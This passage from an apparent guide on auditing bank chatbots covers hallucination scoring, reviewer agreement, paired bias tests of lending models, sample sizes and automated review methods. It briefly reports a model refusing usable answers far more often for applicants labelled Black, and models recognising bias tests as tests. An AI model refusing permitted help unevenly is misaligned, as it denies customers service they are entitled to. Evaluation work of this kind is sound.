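- **Omission:** the output leaves out something the reader needed. The reviewer attaches this code to the whole output because there is no claim to mark. Legal 500 quotes the OCC's concern about outputs that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms", and an answer can mislead by leaving out a condition even if every sentence in it is true.
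- **Wrong calculation:** the chatbot has the right figures but works out the wrong result. The claim is also contradicted, so the bank must not count it twice.
- **Wrong citation:** the passage cited does not support the claim. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that correctly recommends refusing a loan but cites the wrong regulatory clause.

Finally, the reviewer rates each error by the harm it could do to the customer. High severity means the customer could lose money or a right without noticing. Medium means the customer could waste time or take a wrong step that is easy to undo, such as filling in the wrong form. Low means the error is unlikely to change what the customer does or pays. The rating depends on what could reasonably have happened, since the reviewer will seldom know what the customer did next.

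### A fee answer, claim by claim

Suppose a customer withdraws £200 from a cash machine in Madrid with a credit card, then asks what it will cost and how to avoid the fees next time. Under section 4 of its card terms, the bank charges a 3% cash fee and a 2% foreign-currency fee, or £10 in total. Under section 5, it charges interest on cash from the day of the withdrawal.

The chatbot replies: "Your £200 withdrawal carries a 3% cash fee and a 2% foreign-currency fee, £12 in all. You will pay no interest if you clear your balance by the due date. The machine's owner did not add a charge, and most banks would have charged you more. See section 7 of your card terms."

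| Claim or problem | What the reviewer finds | Mark or code | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer withdrew £200 | Matches the account record | Supported | – |
| The cash fee is 3% | Matches section 4 | Supported | – |
| The foreign-currency fee is 2% | Matches section 4 | Supported | – |
| The fees come to £12 | They come to £10 | Contradicted; wrong calculation | Low |
| Paying by the due date avoids interest | Interest runs from the first day | Contradicted | High |
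| The machine's owner added no charge | The record shows only the total withdrawn | Not checkable | – |
| Most banks would have charged more | Nothing in the bank's sources | Unsupported | Low |
| Section 7 sets out the fees | Section 4 does | Wrong citation | Low |
| How to avoid the fees next time | The chatbot did not answer | Omission | Medium |

The claim about interest is the most serious error because it gives the customer no reason to pay early, and the bank will charge interest for each day they wait. The wrong total does little harm here, since the customer will pay £2 less than expected. It still belongs in the log because the same fault could understate another customer's fees.

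The answer contains seven claims about the withdrawal, not counting the citation, which has its own code. Three of the seven are hallucinations, a rate of 43%. If the bank leaves out the claim nobody could check, the rate is three in six, or 50%. If it counts only contradicted claims, the rate is two in seven, or 29%. If it counts whole answers, as the card-servicing plan does with whole conversations, this one counts as wrong.

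### Rates per claim and per answer

The same difficulty could change what Sharma's result means. Suppose the pilot produced 100 outputs in each round, with ten claims in each, and that 142 of the 1,000 claims were false before the controls and 31 after. Depending on how the false claims were distributed, between 15 and 100 outputs would contain at least one before the controls, and between four and 31 would after.

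If false claims occurred independently, about 78 of the 100 outputs would contain at least one before the controls and 27 after. But if false claims were clustered in the same outputs before the controls and spread across different outputs after, the number of outputs with an error would have risen from 15 to 31, even though the error rate per claim fell by more than three quarters. This is unlikely, but a bank can rule it out by reporting both the error rate per claim and the share of outputs with an error.

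Refusals raise a similar problem. Fortune (2023) reported on an early test in which the firm Patronus asked GPT-4-Turbo 150 questions about US company filings. The model answered 29 correctly and 20 wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. It was wrong on 13% of all questions but 41% of those it answered. If a bank divides errors by all questions, it can lower its error rate by making the chatbot refuse more often, which may not help customers.

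The choice of questions also affects the hallucination rate. Mimo V2.5 Pro came second on a public benchmark that ranks models by how little they hallucinate, but last in a test by the vendor JurisTech. That test had only 45 questions, too few for a reliable ranking, and all of them were designed to have no correct answer. A bank's random sample will contain answerable and unanswerable questions in the proportions that customers ask them, so its rate is not comparable with the rate from either test.

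### Errors with figures in tables

Wrong numbers are easy to overlook because they look like right ones. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for financial tables, measured how often models produce them. The researchers hid single figures in the annual reports of 453 large US companies and asked each model to restore them from the tables and nearby text. For example, if the hidden figure was an increase in revenue, the model might have to find both years' revenues in a table and subtract. The company's own figure was the correct answer, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was reasonable.

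Across 2,406 hidden figures, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 4.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1% and GPT-4.1 10.8%. These models were current in 2025, and their successors may have different error rates. Several smaller models were wrong more than half the time.

The test set also has faults. The researchers kept a figure only if the same three models all agreed that it could be worked out from the report. Human experts checked an earlier set and found that 11 of the 287 figures that had passed this filter could not be worked out. If the same share applies to the main set, about 90 of its figures have no findable answer, which could account for many of Claude Sonnet 4's roughly 106 errors. But the filter may also have removed the hardest figures, since the models were likely to disagree on those, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore understate the difficulty.

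The main set contained only ten figures that required the most complex calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got one wrong and Claude Sonnet 4 got two. These are the 10% to 20% failure rates that the researchers emphasise for even the best models. Two errors in ten are consistent with a true error rate from about 3% to 56%.

The individual mistakes are more useful to a reviewer. In one, an investment fund paid $20.2 million for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each took 90% of the purchase price and gave $55.9 million. They ignored the mortgage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out from a table and subtracted before taking 90%. Both figures in the wrong calculation appear in the report, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have passed the answer. The reviewer has to redo the calculation and check that it was the right one to use.

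Another common mistake was to get the digits right but the scale wrong, such as writing $150 instead of $150 million. Correcting this error alone would have raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, from 37.0% to 57.7%. A bank could add a code for scale errors if its systems summarise company accounts, but it will rarely need one for a card chatbot.

A scoring sheet also needs a rule on rounding. Zhang and colleagues treat two numbers as equal if they match after rounding to the less precise of the two, so $1.23 billion matches $1,230 million. They judge precision by the last nonzero digit. This makes sense for company revenues but would be far too lenient for fees, because a quoted fee of £10 would match a true fee of £14, which rounds to £10 at the nearest ten. A bank should require fees to be correct to the penny unless the chatbot has clearly given an estimate.

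### Recording the cause

Pesaranghader and Li group the causes of hallucinations under the model, the data and the context, to help choose the right repair. They argue that it is inefficient to retrain a model because its information is out of date when the bank could have it look up current documents.

The false claim about interest in the fee answer could belong to any of the three groups. If the chatbot's document store still held the terms of an expired offer, the cause is the data, and the bank should remove the document. If the system looked up the rules for purchases instead of cash, the cause is the context, and the bank should improve the search. The consultancy EY lists such retrieval failures among the common causes of errors in its own systems. If the chatbot received section 5 but still gave the wrong rule, the model is the likely cause, and the bank might have the chatbot quote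 the section word for word.

If the log doesn't show what the chatbot looked up, reviewers should record the cause as unknown, because a guess could lead the bank to fix the wrong part. They should also mark the claim before considering the cause. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows the document store is out of date might excuse an answer that would still mislead the customer.

### Agreement between reviewers

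Two reviewers using the same sheet will sometimes disagree, so a bank should have them score some of the same outputs separately and compare the results. For example, each could mark the same 200 claims as right or wrong.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 8 | 6 |
| First reviewer: right | 6 | 180 |

The reviewers agreed on 188 of the 200 claims, or 94%, but most of that agreement was on claims that were obviously right. They agreed on only eight of the 20 claims that at least one of them marked as wrong.

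Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer marked 14 claims, or 7%, as wrong. If they had chosen those claims at random, they would have agreed on about 87% of claims (0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93). They actually agreed on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reviewer had marked half the claims as wrong, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

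Zhang and colleagues report a multi-rater kappa of 0.905 among financial experts who judged whether a figure could be worked out from the report, not whether a model had hallucinated. The experts considered about 27% of the figures answerable, so this kappa corresponds to agreement on roughly 96% of all the figures. If reviewers marked only 7% of claims as wrong, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.71. A bank whose reviewers reached 0.71 on its chatbot's answers would therefore have about the same raw agreement as these experts, despite the much lower kappa.

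Judging hallucinations may also be harder, because reviewers have to decide how much support a claim needs. In the fee answer, one reviewer might mark the remark about other banks as unsupported, while another might dismiss it as harmless sales talk. Even careful reviewers could disagree this way if the only question on their sheet is whether a claim is "right".

The bank should look for such patterns in the disagreements before it retrains the reviewers. Suppose eight of the 12 disputed claims compare the bank with its competitors. The bank adds a rule that such comparisons are unsupported unless an approved source backs them, and both reviewers now mark all eight as wrong. Their agreement rises to 98% of the claims, and kappa rises to 0.88. This doesn't prove that they are right, since both may overlook the same error, a problem covered in a later section. The error rate each reviewer finds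 also rises, from 7% to 9%, although the chatbot's answers are the same. The bank should therefore start a new baseline whenever it changes the definition, as it would after changing the model.

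## Looking for bias with identical cases and different customers

Reading answers one at a time rarely reveals unequal treatment. Suppose two customers ask the card assistant how to dispute a charge. One gets the steps, the deadline and an offer to open the dispute. The other gets only the steps and the deadline. Both answers are accurate and polite, so a reviewer would pass them. But if younger customers got the offer 80% of the time and older ones 60%, many older customers would have to do more to get their money back, and reviewers would have recorded no errors.

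A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, which also hides the pattern. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared the replies of OpenAI's models when the user's name was changed. When a user asked for five projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested either educational or engineering projects, in proportions that differed between two names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", both names got the same mix. A single reply to each name could not have reliably shown whether the proportions differed. Some differences, such as simpler language for one group, can be detected only across thousands of chats.

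### The 2024 mortgage experiment

A paired test, like the one in the Hong Kong trials, compares the results of two requests that differ only in a signal of the customer's group. If the results consistently differ, the signal is the likely cause. The idea is older than generative AI. In a well-known 2004 study that Eloundou and colleagues describe, researchers sent employers fictitious applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

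Bowen, Stein and colleagues applied the method to lending in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, labelling the applicant Black or white and setting the credit score at 640, 715 or 790. Everything else, including income, debts and property value, stayed the same. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

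The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. The gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores. With a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, a Black applicant would have paid about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white applicant.

All eight models in the study suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approvals were a less sensitive measure because two models from Meta approved nearly everyone. A bank that tested only approvals could have missed the bias in the rates those two models suggested.

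The gaps were also smaller when the signal of race was less direct. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the racial label with a name that most people associate with one race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. When they used only the applicant's city, they found an interest gap of 0.06 points and no significant gap in approvals. These weaker signals are more realistic, since a bank's chatbot is more likely to receive a customer's name or address than a statement of their race.

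The researchers then added an instruction to use no bias. The approval gap disappeared, but the interest rate gap only narrowed from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Average interest rates for white applicants also fell, by about 0.11 points, so a bank that tried this instruction would need to check its effect on all applicants. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

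### Tests of newer models

Tests that vary customers' names have found little or no racial gap in newer models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3, a mid-sized Google model, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white Americans. The model showed no racial gap in its approvals or in how strongly it favoured approval over refusal. The two researchers work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity.

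In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending, hiring and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if the models treated everyone alike. The lending part used only 12 loan profiles, each tested with 40 names, so it is limited evidence about other kinds of borrower.

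These results don't prove that the gap found in 2024 has gone. The newer tests used names, so they should be compared with the 1.3-point approval gap, not the 8.5-point one. The prompt can also affect the size of a gap. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, a 2025 experiment in which models acted as loan officers, found that racial gaps in interest rates were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt contained more financial information. A bank should therefore test its system with the prompts it uses in practice.

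Customers also reveal their background in how they write. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite 1,000 US consumer finance complaints in 36 styles, varying signs of the writer's age, education, social status and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Styles associated with older, college-educated and wealthier people got slightly better remedies, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point.

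Individual decisions were much less steady. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Most of these differences cancelled out between groups, but they would still matter to a customer who missed a refund because of how they phrased a complaint. A bank should report this instability separately from any gap between groups.

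Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting reduced the education gap in the overall remedy by 94% and the social-status gap by 87%. For Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text, it reversed the age and education gaps. The rewriting did not make individual decisions detectably steadier for either system. A bank that adopts such a fix has to repeat the whole test, because a fix that works on one model may create a new gap in another.

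### Indicators a bank can record

Reviewers can record several bias indicators on the same sheet they use for factual errors. The table separates indicators a reviewer can mark on a single output from those that appear only when the bank compares customer groups.

| Indicator | On one output | Only in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or escalation | Whether the assistant refused or passed the customer to staff, and whether it should have | It refuses one group more often for the same question |
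| Completeness | Which necessary points are missing | Its answers to one group leave out more |
| Tone | Open rudeness or condescension | Its answers to one group are slightly colder on average |
| Product offered | Which product, and whether it fits the customer's stated needs | It steers one group towards costlier or simpler products |
| Errors by language | Each false statement | Its error rate is higher in one language |
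| Stereotyped wording | An explicit generalisation about a group | It makes different assumptions about identical customers |

Refusals belong on the list even when the answers look fair. In the mortgage experiment, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost every white applicant but for only 74% of applicants labelled Black, even with up to ten attempts. A reviewer might have approved of one of these refusals, because the model sometimes explained that race should not affect a lending decision, but across all the applications it gave Black applicants less service.

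Differences in the products a model suggests can be equally hard to spot. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains language model advice that gave men broader tax and estate planning, including trusts, and women narrower tips on saving tax. A reviewer could confirm that the tips were correct and suitable and still miss that the model had left out an option it offered to men.

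An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant shows how reviewers can mark answers individually and then compare the results. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, asked the assistant 720 questions in six varieties of English. They marked each answer for incorrectness and for "unsureness", such as an unnecessary request for more details, and then compared the rates across the varieties. When a question about a product included the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", the assistant was wrong 6% of the time. When the question left out the verb ("This jacket machine washable?"), as is common in African American and Singaporean English, it was wrong 69% of the time, searching for other products instead of answering.

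That finding gives the developer a specific problem to fix, which an average gap would not. A bank could run the same test on its card assistant with questions such as "My payment late?"

Software can count the words in each answer, but a shorter answer is not necessarily worse. Tone requires judgement, and knowing the customer's group may influence reviewers, so the bank can give them only the answers, in random order and with names removed. An automated judge could help review more answers, but Eloundou and colleagues found that theirs matched human ratings of harmful stereotypes well for gender and less well for race. People would have to check its scores separately for each kind of bias.

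A difference also counts as bias only if there is no legitimate reason for it. A 30-year-old saving for retirement can reasonably get a longer investment plan than a 60-year-old. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of AI advice, discusses a harder case in which a model gives more cautious investment advice to racial minorities. Race correlates with wealth, and customers with less money may be less able to absorb losses, so some people might defend this difference. But a bank can ask customers about their savings, so it doesn't need to let the model guess them from a name.

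### How many outputs a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes far more outputs than looking for one error. Suppose the assistant gives incomplete answers to 5% of one group and 8% of another. The bank accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of outputs needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

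With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, this gives about 1,060 outputs per group, or 2,120 in total. With only 300 per group, the bank would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time.

The samples in the earlier card-servicing example were too small to compare the assistant's reliability in English and Spanish. Reviewers found errors in three of 299 English conversations and nine of 299 Spanish ones. Even if the assistant were equally reliable in both languages, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer spoken questions, found that the share of low-quality answers ranged from 15% to 33% across accents and genders within a model. The difference was not statistically significant with the sample available.

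Paired tests usually need fewer outputs because a difficult question is difficult for both versions of the customer. Suppose the bank puts 434 questions to the assistant twice, once from a customer aged 30 and once from one aged 70. Both answers are incomplete for 17 questions. Only the younger customer's answer is incomplete for another four, and only the older customer's for another 17. The assistant therefore gives incomplete answers to 4.8% of the younger customer's questions and 7.8% of the older customer's. The evidence that age matters comes from the 21 questions where only one answer is incomplete. If age made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to 17 would occur less than once in 100 tests.

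The required number of pairs is:

n = (1.96 × √q + 0.842 × √(q − d²))² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two rates, and q is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the problem. With d = 0.03 and q = 0.05, the bank needs 434 pairs, or 868 outputs instead of 2,120. If problems in one answer were unrelated to problems in the other, q would rise to about 0.12 and the bank would need about 1,060 pairs, which is about as many outputs as it would need without pairing.

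Detecting very small gaps takes large samples, even with pairing. In Priest's test, GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases and made different decisions within 3.8% of pairs. At those rates, detecting a half-point gap would take about 12,000 pairs, compared with roughly 51,000 complaints per group without pairing. The same calculation helps show whether a test that found no gap was large enough to detect one. To detect the 1.3-point approval gap that names produced in 2024, a bank would need about 1,400 pairs if 3% of the paired decisions differed, but about 4,600 if 10% did.

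A bank can check whether its bias test works by planting a known difference. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They recovered the large ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. A bank could delete the dispute deadline from 3% of the answers for one customer group and see whether its reviewers and calculations detect the gap.

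The bank should also run some cases twice without changing the customer's group. If two answers to the same 30-year-old differ as often as answers to a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, the differences alone are not evidence of bias. The bank then has to check whether the differences between the two ages consistently favour one of them.

### What paired tests miss about real customers

Real customers from different groups may ask different questions, or word the same question differently. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how much these differences affect the advice. They asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for financial advice and sent the requests to GPT-5.2. The model recommended that men put more of their savings than women into diversified stock funds.

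To find out why, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". The label accounted for about one-third of the gap, and the rest came from differences in what men and women had written. A paired test that changed only the stated gender would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the gap.

Whether the other two-thirds is bias depends on why the advice differed. The cautious advice may have suited the women if more of them wrote that they could not afford a loss, but it served them badly if the model treated polite or tentative phrasing as a sign that they feared risk. Reviewers have to read the requests to find out which happened, whereas most of a bias review relies more on counting.

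Vohra and Ravikiran note that a name can suggest social class as well as race, and that models may not recognise every name as the researchers intended. Rewriting a customer's whole message gives a stronger signal but can change the facts. Two AI auditors checked a sample of Priest's rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy; one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged rewrites barely altered the results, but a bank should have people check at least a sample of its own rewrites.

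Paired tests also become harder as a conversation continues. If the assistant's first replies to two customers differ, their next questions may differ too, and the conversations are then no longer comparable. For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues compared only replies to the first message. A bank that did the same could miss an assistant that answered everyone's first question well but stopped helping some customers sooner when they asked follow-up questions.

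Some tests may also be too obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. A bank should send each version in a separate session, so that the system never processes the versions together.

The alternative is to compare outputs for real customers, but a raw gap between groups does not prove bias either. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), racial gaps in US denial rates shrank by roughly half once the analysis allowed for differences between applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the gap in denials to observable risk factors. Factors the researchers could not observe directly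 explained at least some of the remaining one to two percentage points.

A chatbot review should also compare older and younger customers who asked about the same thing. If older customers ask more often about disputes, which the assistant passes to staff, they will have a higher escalation rate even if the assistant treats everyone alike. But the bank should not adjust for every difference between customers. If the assistant misinterprets messages that leave out "is", adjusting for grammar would hide the resulting gap in the report without improving anyone's answers.

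### When the bank does not know a customer's group

To compare real customers, the bank must know which group they belong to. It usually knows their age and the language they used, but often not their ethnicity, religion or disability. As Bowen and colleagues explain, US mortgage lenders collect data on protected characteristics for later analysis but cannot legally use it in their decisions. For most other consumer credit, US law generally prevents lenders from asking about race. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. Even where a bank is allowed to ask, many customers won't answer, and those who do may not be typical.

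A proxy is information the bank already has that it uses to estimate a missing characteristic. Elliott and colleagues (2009), whose method *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) cites, used the US Census Bureau's surname list to improve estimates of race and ethnicity. An address can refine such an estimate. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The customer's neighbourhood is home to two in every 10,000 members of group A nationally, but only 0.5 in every 10,000 members of group B. The chance that the customer belongs to group A is:

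(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 86%

The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with this surname are no more likely than others to live there. Its accuracy also depends on how separately the groups live. In Georgia, 92% of Stonecrest residents are Black, compared with 10% in Alpharetta, so knowing which city a customer lives in helps estimate whether they are Black. In Montana, the shares are 1.2% in Great Falls and 0.6% in Bozeman, so knowing the city helps very little.

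Mistakes in the proxy tend to make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the true rates of incomplete answers are 5% and 8%, and one in five customers assigned to each group belongs to the other. The bank would observe rates of 5.6% and 7.4%, a gap of 1.8 points instead of 3. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 2,940 outputs per group instead of 1,060. This example assumes that misclassified customers are typical of their own group. If the proxy mainly identifies people in segregated neighbourhoods, and those people get worse service than the rest of their group, the proxy could exaggerate the gap.

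These errors are a good reason never to use a proxy in a decision about an individual. They matter less when the bank estimates a group average, as long as it uses the probabilities instead of assigning each customer to one group, and reports the uncertainty.

Customers may also object that a bank has no business guessing their ethnicity, however accurate the guess. The bank can limit the intrusion by having a separate team make the estimates, keeping them out of customer files and deleting them after the analysis. These steps would also help prevent the chatbot or a lending model from using the estimates. They don't fully answer the objection, because customers still haven't agreed to have their ethnicity estimated. But without any estimate, the bank could treat an ethnic group badly for years and have no way of noticing.

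Names and addresses also reflect wealth, so a gap between neighbourhoods could be due to income or different banking needs rather than ethnicity. Comparing customers with similar accounts and questions reduces this problem but rarely removes it. The bank may still need to fix the gap, because a chatbot that gives people in poorer neighbourhoods worse answers to the same questions is a problem whatever the cause.

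A paired test doesn't need proxies because the bank invents the customer. To include the way real people write, the bank could also pay volunteers to state their age, ethnicity and first language and ask questions through test accounts. Choukhmane and colleagues gathered their requests in a similar way. But the volunteers would know that the answers they received had no consequences, and might write more calmly than a customer whose card had just been stolen.

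## Choosing which outputs reviewers see

In the earlier chatbot example, reviewers who read a random 2% of the answers found only 20 of the 1,000 wrong ones. They could find more if the bank first ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tried several ways of ranking answers to financial questions and measured the share of errors in the most suspicious 10%, 20% and 30%.

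### An experiment with financial questions

The main test set, FinQA, consists of questions that financial analysts wrote about large US companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. For each question, a model had to find the relevant figures in an excerpt with a table and use them to calculate something such as a change or a ratio. Wang put about 6,100 questions to three small open models. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 30% of them, Gemma 2 9B on 32% and Llama 3.1 8B on 40%. A program marked an answer right if it was within 2% of the reference answer, after allowing for differences of scale such as a percentage written as a decimal. No people reviewed the answers, so the results depend on the assumption that a reviewer recognises every error.

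Some signals come from the probabilities a model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. Low probabilities can indicate doubt. Another signal, P(True), measures how strongly the model favours "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. Wang also trained a classifier that combined P(True) with the word probabilities.

The probe uses the model's internal activity instead. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every word it processes. Wang took the numbers from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged them over the whole answer, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from these averages whether the answer is right. Wang trained the regression on answers that the program had already marked and tested it only on documents not used in training.

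A two-stage policy first selects the answers that look most doubtful from the output, then fills the remaining review slots with those the probe ranks as most suspicious. Wang chose how to divide the slots between the two stages on one half of the data and measured the results on the other half.

| Model | Answers reviewed | Random review | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
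| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 10% | 22% | 22% | 27% | 27% |
| | 20% | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| | 30% | 30% | 50% | 51% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 10% | 18% | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| | 20% | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| | 30% | 30% | 44% | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| | 20% | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| | 30% | 30% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 54% |

The last five columns give the share of all errors caught. For Qwen, about 1,840 of the 6,105 answers are wrong, and a 20% budget lets reviewers read about 1,220. Random review would find about 370 of the errors, P(True) about 680 and the probe about 830. Even a perfect ranking would find only about two-thirds, because there are more wrong answers than reviews.

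At that budget, the probe beat P(True) by 7.5 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 3.4 to 11.6) and 12 points for Gemma (95% interval 7.6 to 16.6). For Llama, the probe only matched the combined output signals. The two-stage policy improved on the probe by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which could be chance, so a bank with a probe would lose little by ranking outputs on it alone.

### Errors the model repeats

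Wang also had the models answer each question another eight times, and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. About 62% of Qwen's errors were confident, compared with 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's. Output signals tend to miss these errors. With a 20% review budget, P(True) caught 23% of Qwen's confident errors and 22% of Gemma's, hardly more than random review. It caught only 7% of Llama's, far fewer than random review, because it selected answers that looked doubtful.

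The probe caught 40% of the confident errors for Qwen, 33% for Gemma and 26% for Llama. The two-stage policy, which allocated four-fifths of the budget to the output signals, caught only 16% of Llama's. A version of the probe that reads the model's activity before the model starts to answer caught 30% to 38%. A bank could in principle use this version to pass a risky question to staff before the customer receives an answer.

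One hallucination check that Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest is to run the same prompt several times and treat inconsistent answers as a warning. This check misses errors that the model repeats, so more than six in ten of Qwen's errors would have passed it. Many were calculations in which the model found the right figures but used the wrong operation, such as dividing by the later year's revenue instead of the earlier year's.

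### Obstacles to using a probe in a bank

A bank can use a probe only if it can read the model's internal activity, so it usually has to run the model itself. Banks that rent a model through a supplier's interface are limited to signals such as P(True), plus word probabilities if the supplier provides them.

The probe also has to be trained on errors from the same kind of task it will check. Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables in annual reports, and then did the reverse. In both directions, it usually ranked answers worse than the model's own output signals. A probe trained on fee questions might therefore be of little use for disputed payments.

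Collecting enough errors for the probe would be hard if the system is usually right. On TAT-QA, the probe had only about 140 to 290 wrong answers per model and showed no clear advantage over the combined output signals. At a 1% error rate, reviewers would have to read about 14,000 randomly chosen conversations to find even 140 with errors.

The results may also not extend to larger models or to answers in ordinary prose, neither of which Wang tested. If they did, and a bank reviewed the most suspicious 20% of the 100,000 monthly answers in the earlier example, reviewers would catch about 450 of the 1,000 errors instead of 200. But they would have to read 20,000 answers, almost 98% of them correct.

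### Using stated confidence to divide a sample

A bank with a rented model can prompt it for a numerical confidence score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this on multiple-choice questions. Answers with higher scores were more often correct, but the scores themselves were unreliable. On questions with images, all eight models had average confidence scores above their actual accuracy, one of them by almost 60 percentage points.

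*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* therefore uses confidence only to sort answers into groups. The auditor draws a random sample from each group and weights the results by the group's size, as the card-servicing example did with languages. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the text questions correctly. Dividing 200 checks in proportion to group size gave an estimate of that accuracy that was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample. Dividing them equally among the groups gave an estimate that was off by 4.6 points, because too many checks went to small groups. Reading extra low-confidence answers can help a bank find errors, but it may make the estimated error rate less accurate.

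### Automated scores in the HCAT framework

Automated judges can score outputs without access to the model that wrote them. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented HCAT, an early framework for banks, in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*. They worked at Wells Fargo, the software company H2O.ai and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. HCAT tests systems that answer from a fixed set of documents, as a bank's chatbot might answer from its product terms.

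The first step is to produce test questions. Software groups the documents by topic and samples some from every group, and a language model writes questions about them. Some questions can be answered with a single fact, and others require information from several documents. Because the sample includes every topic, the tests cover business cards even if customers seldom ask about them. But a model's questions may be clearer than those of a customer who has just lost a card, so the bank still has to review real conversations.

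HCAT then scores the answers. To measure whether an answer is grounded in its source, software turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the most similar sentence in the source. The answer's score is the average of these similarities. Nine sentences at 0.95 and one invented sentence at 0.40 still average about 0.9, so Sudjianto and colleagues also single out the least similar sentence. They propose another score based on natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one text follows from another. This score is better suited to catching wrong figures, such as the £53 fee in the earlier example, because they hardly affect similarity.

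The last step calibrates the automated scores against human judgement. People mark a sample of answers as grounded or not, and a logistic regression converts each score into the probability that a person would call the answer grounded. Another sample of human marks is then used to set the minimum probability at which a label remains possible. If that minimum is 30%, an answer with a 90% probability of being grounded gets only that label. An answer with a 55% probability could have either label, so it goes to a person.

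With a 90% confidence level, the possible labels include the human label for at least 90% of answers on average. This guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If 99% of answers are grounded, software that called every answer grounded would meet the guarantee and catch no hallucinations. Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method but do not measure how many hallucinations it finds.

### Correcting a judge with a random sample

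For any automated hallucination score, Bhattacharyya and colleagues want a human sample to establish how large its error could be. The bank can use the same sample to correct the judge's error rate. Let J be the judge's mark for an output and H the reviewer's, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. For every output:

H = J + (H − J)

The same is true of the averages over all outputs. The bank knows the average of J because the judge has scored everything. It doesn't know the average of H − J, but it can estimate it from a random sample that people have also reviewed:

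estimated error rate = average of J over all outputs + average of H − J in the random sample

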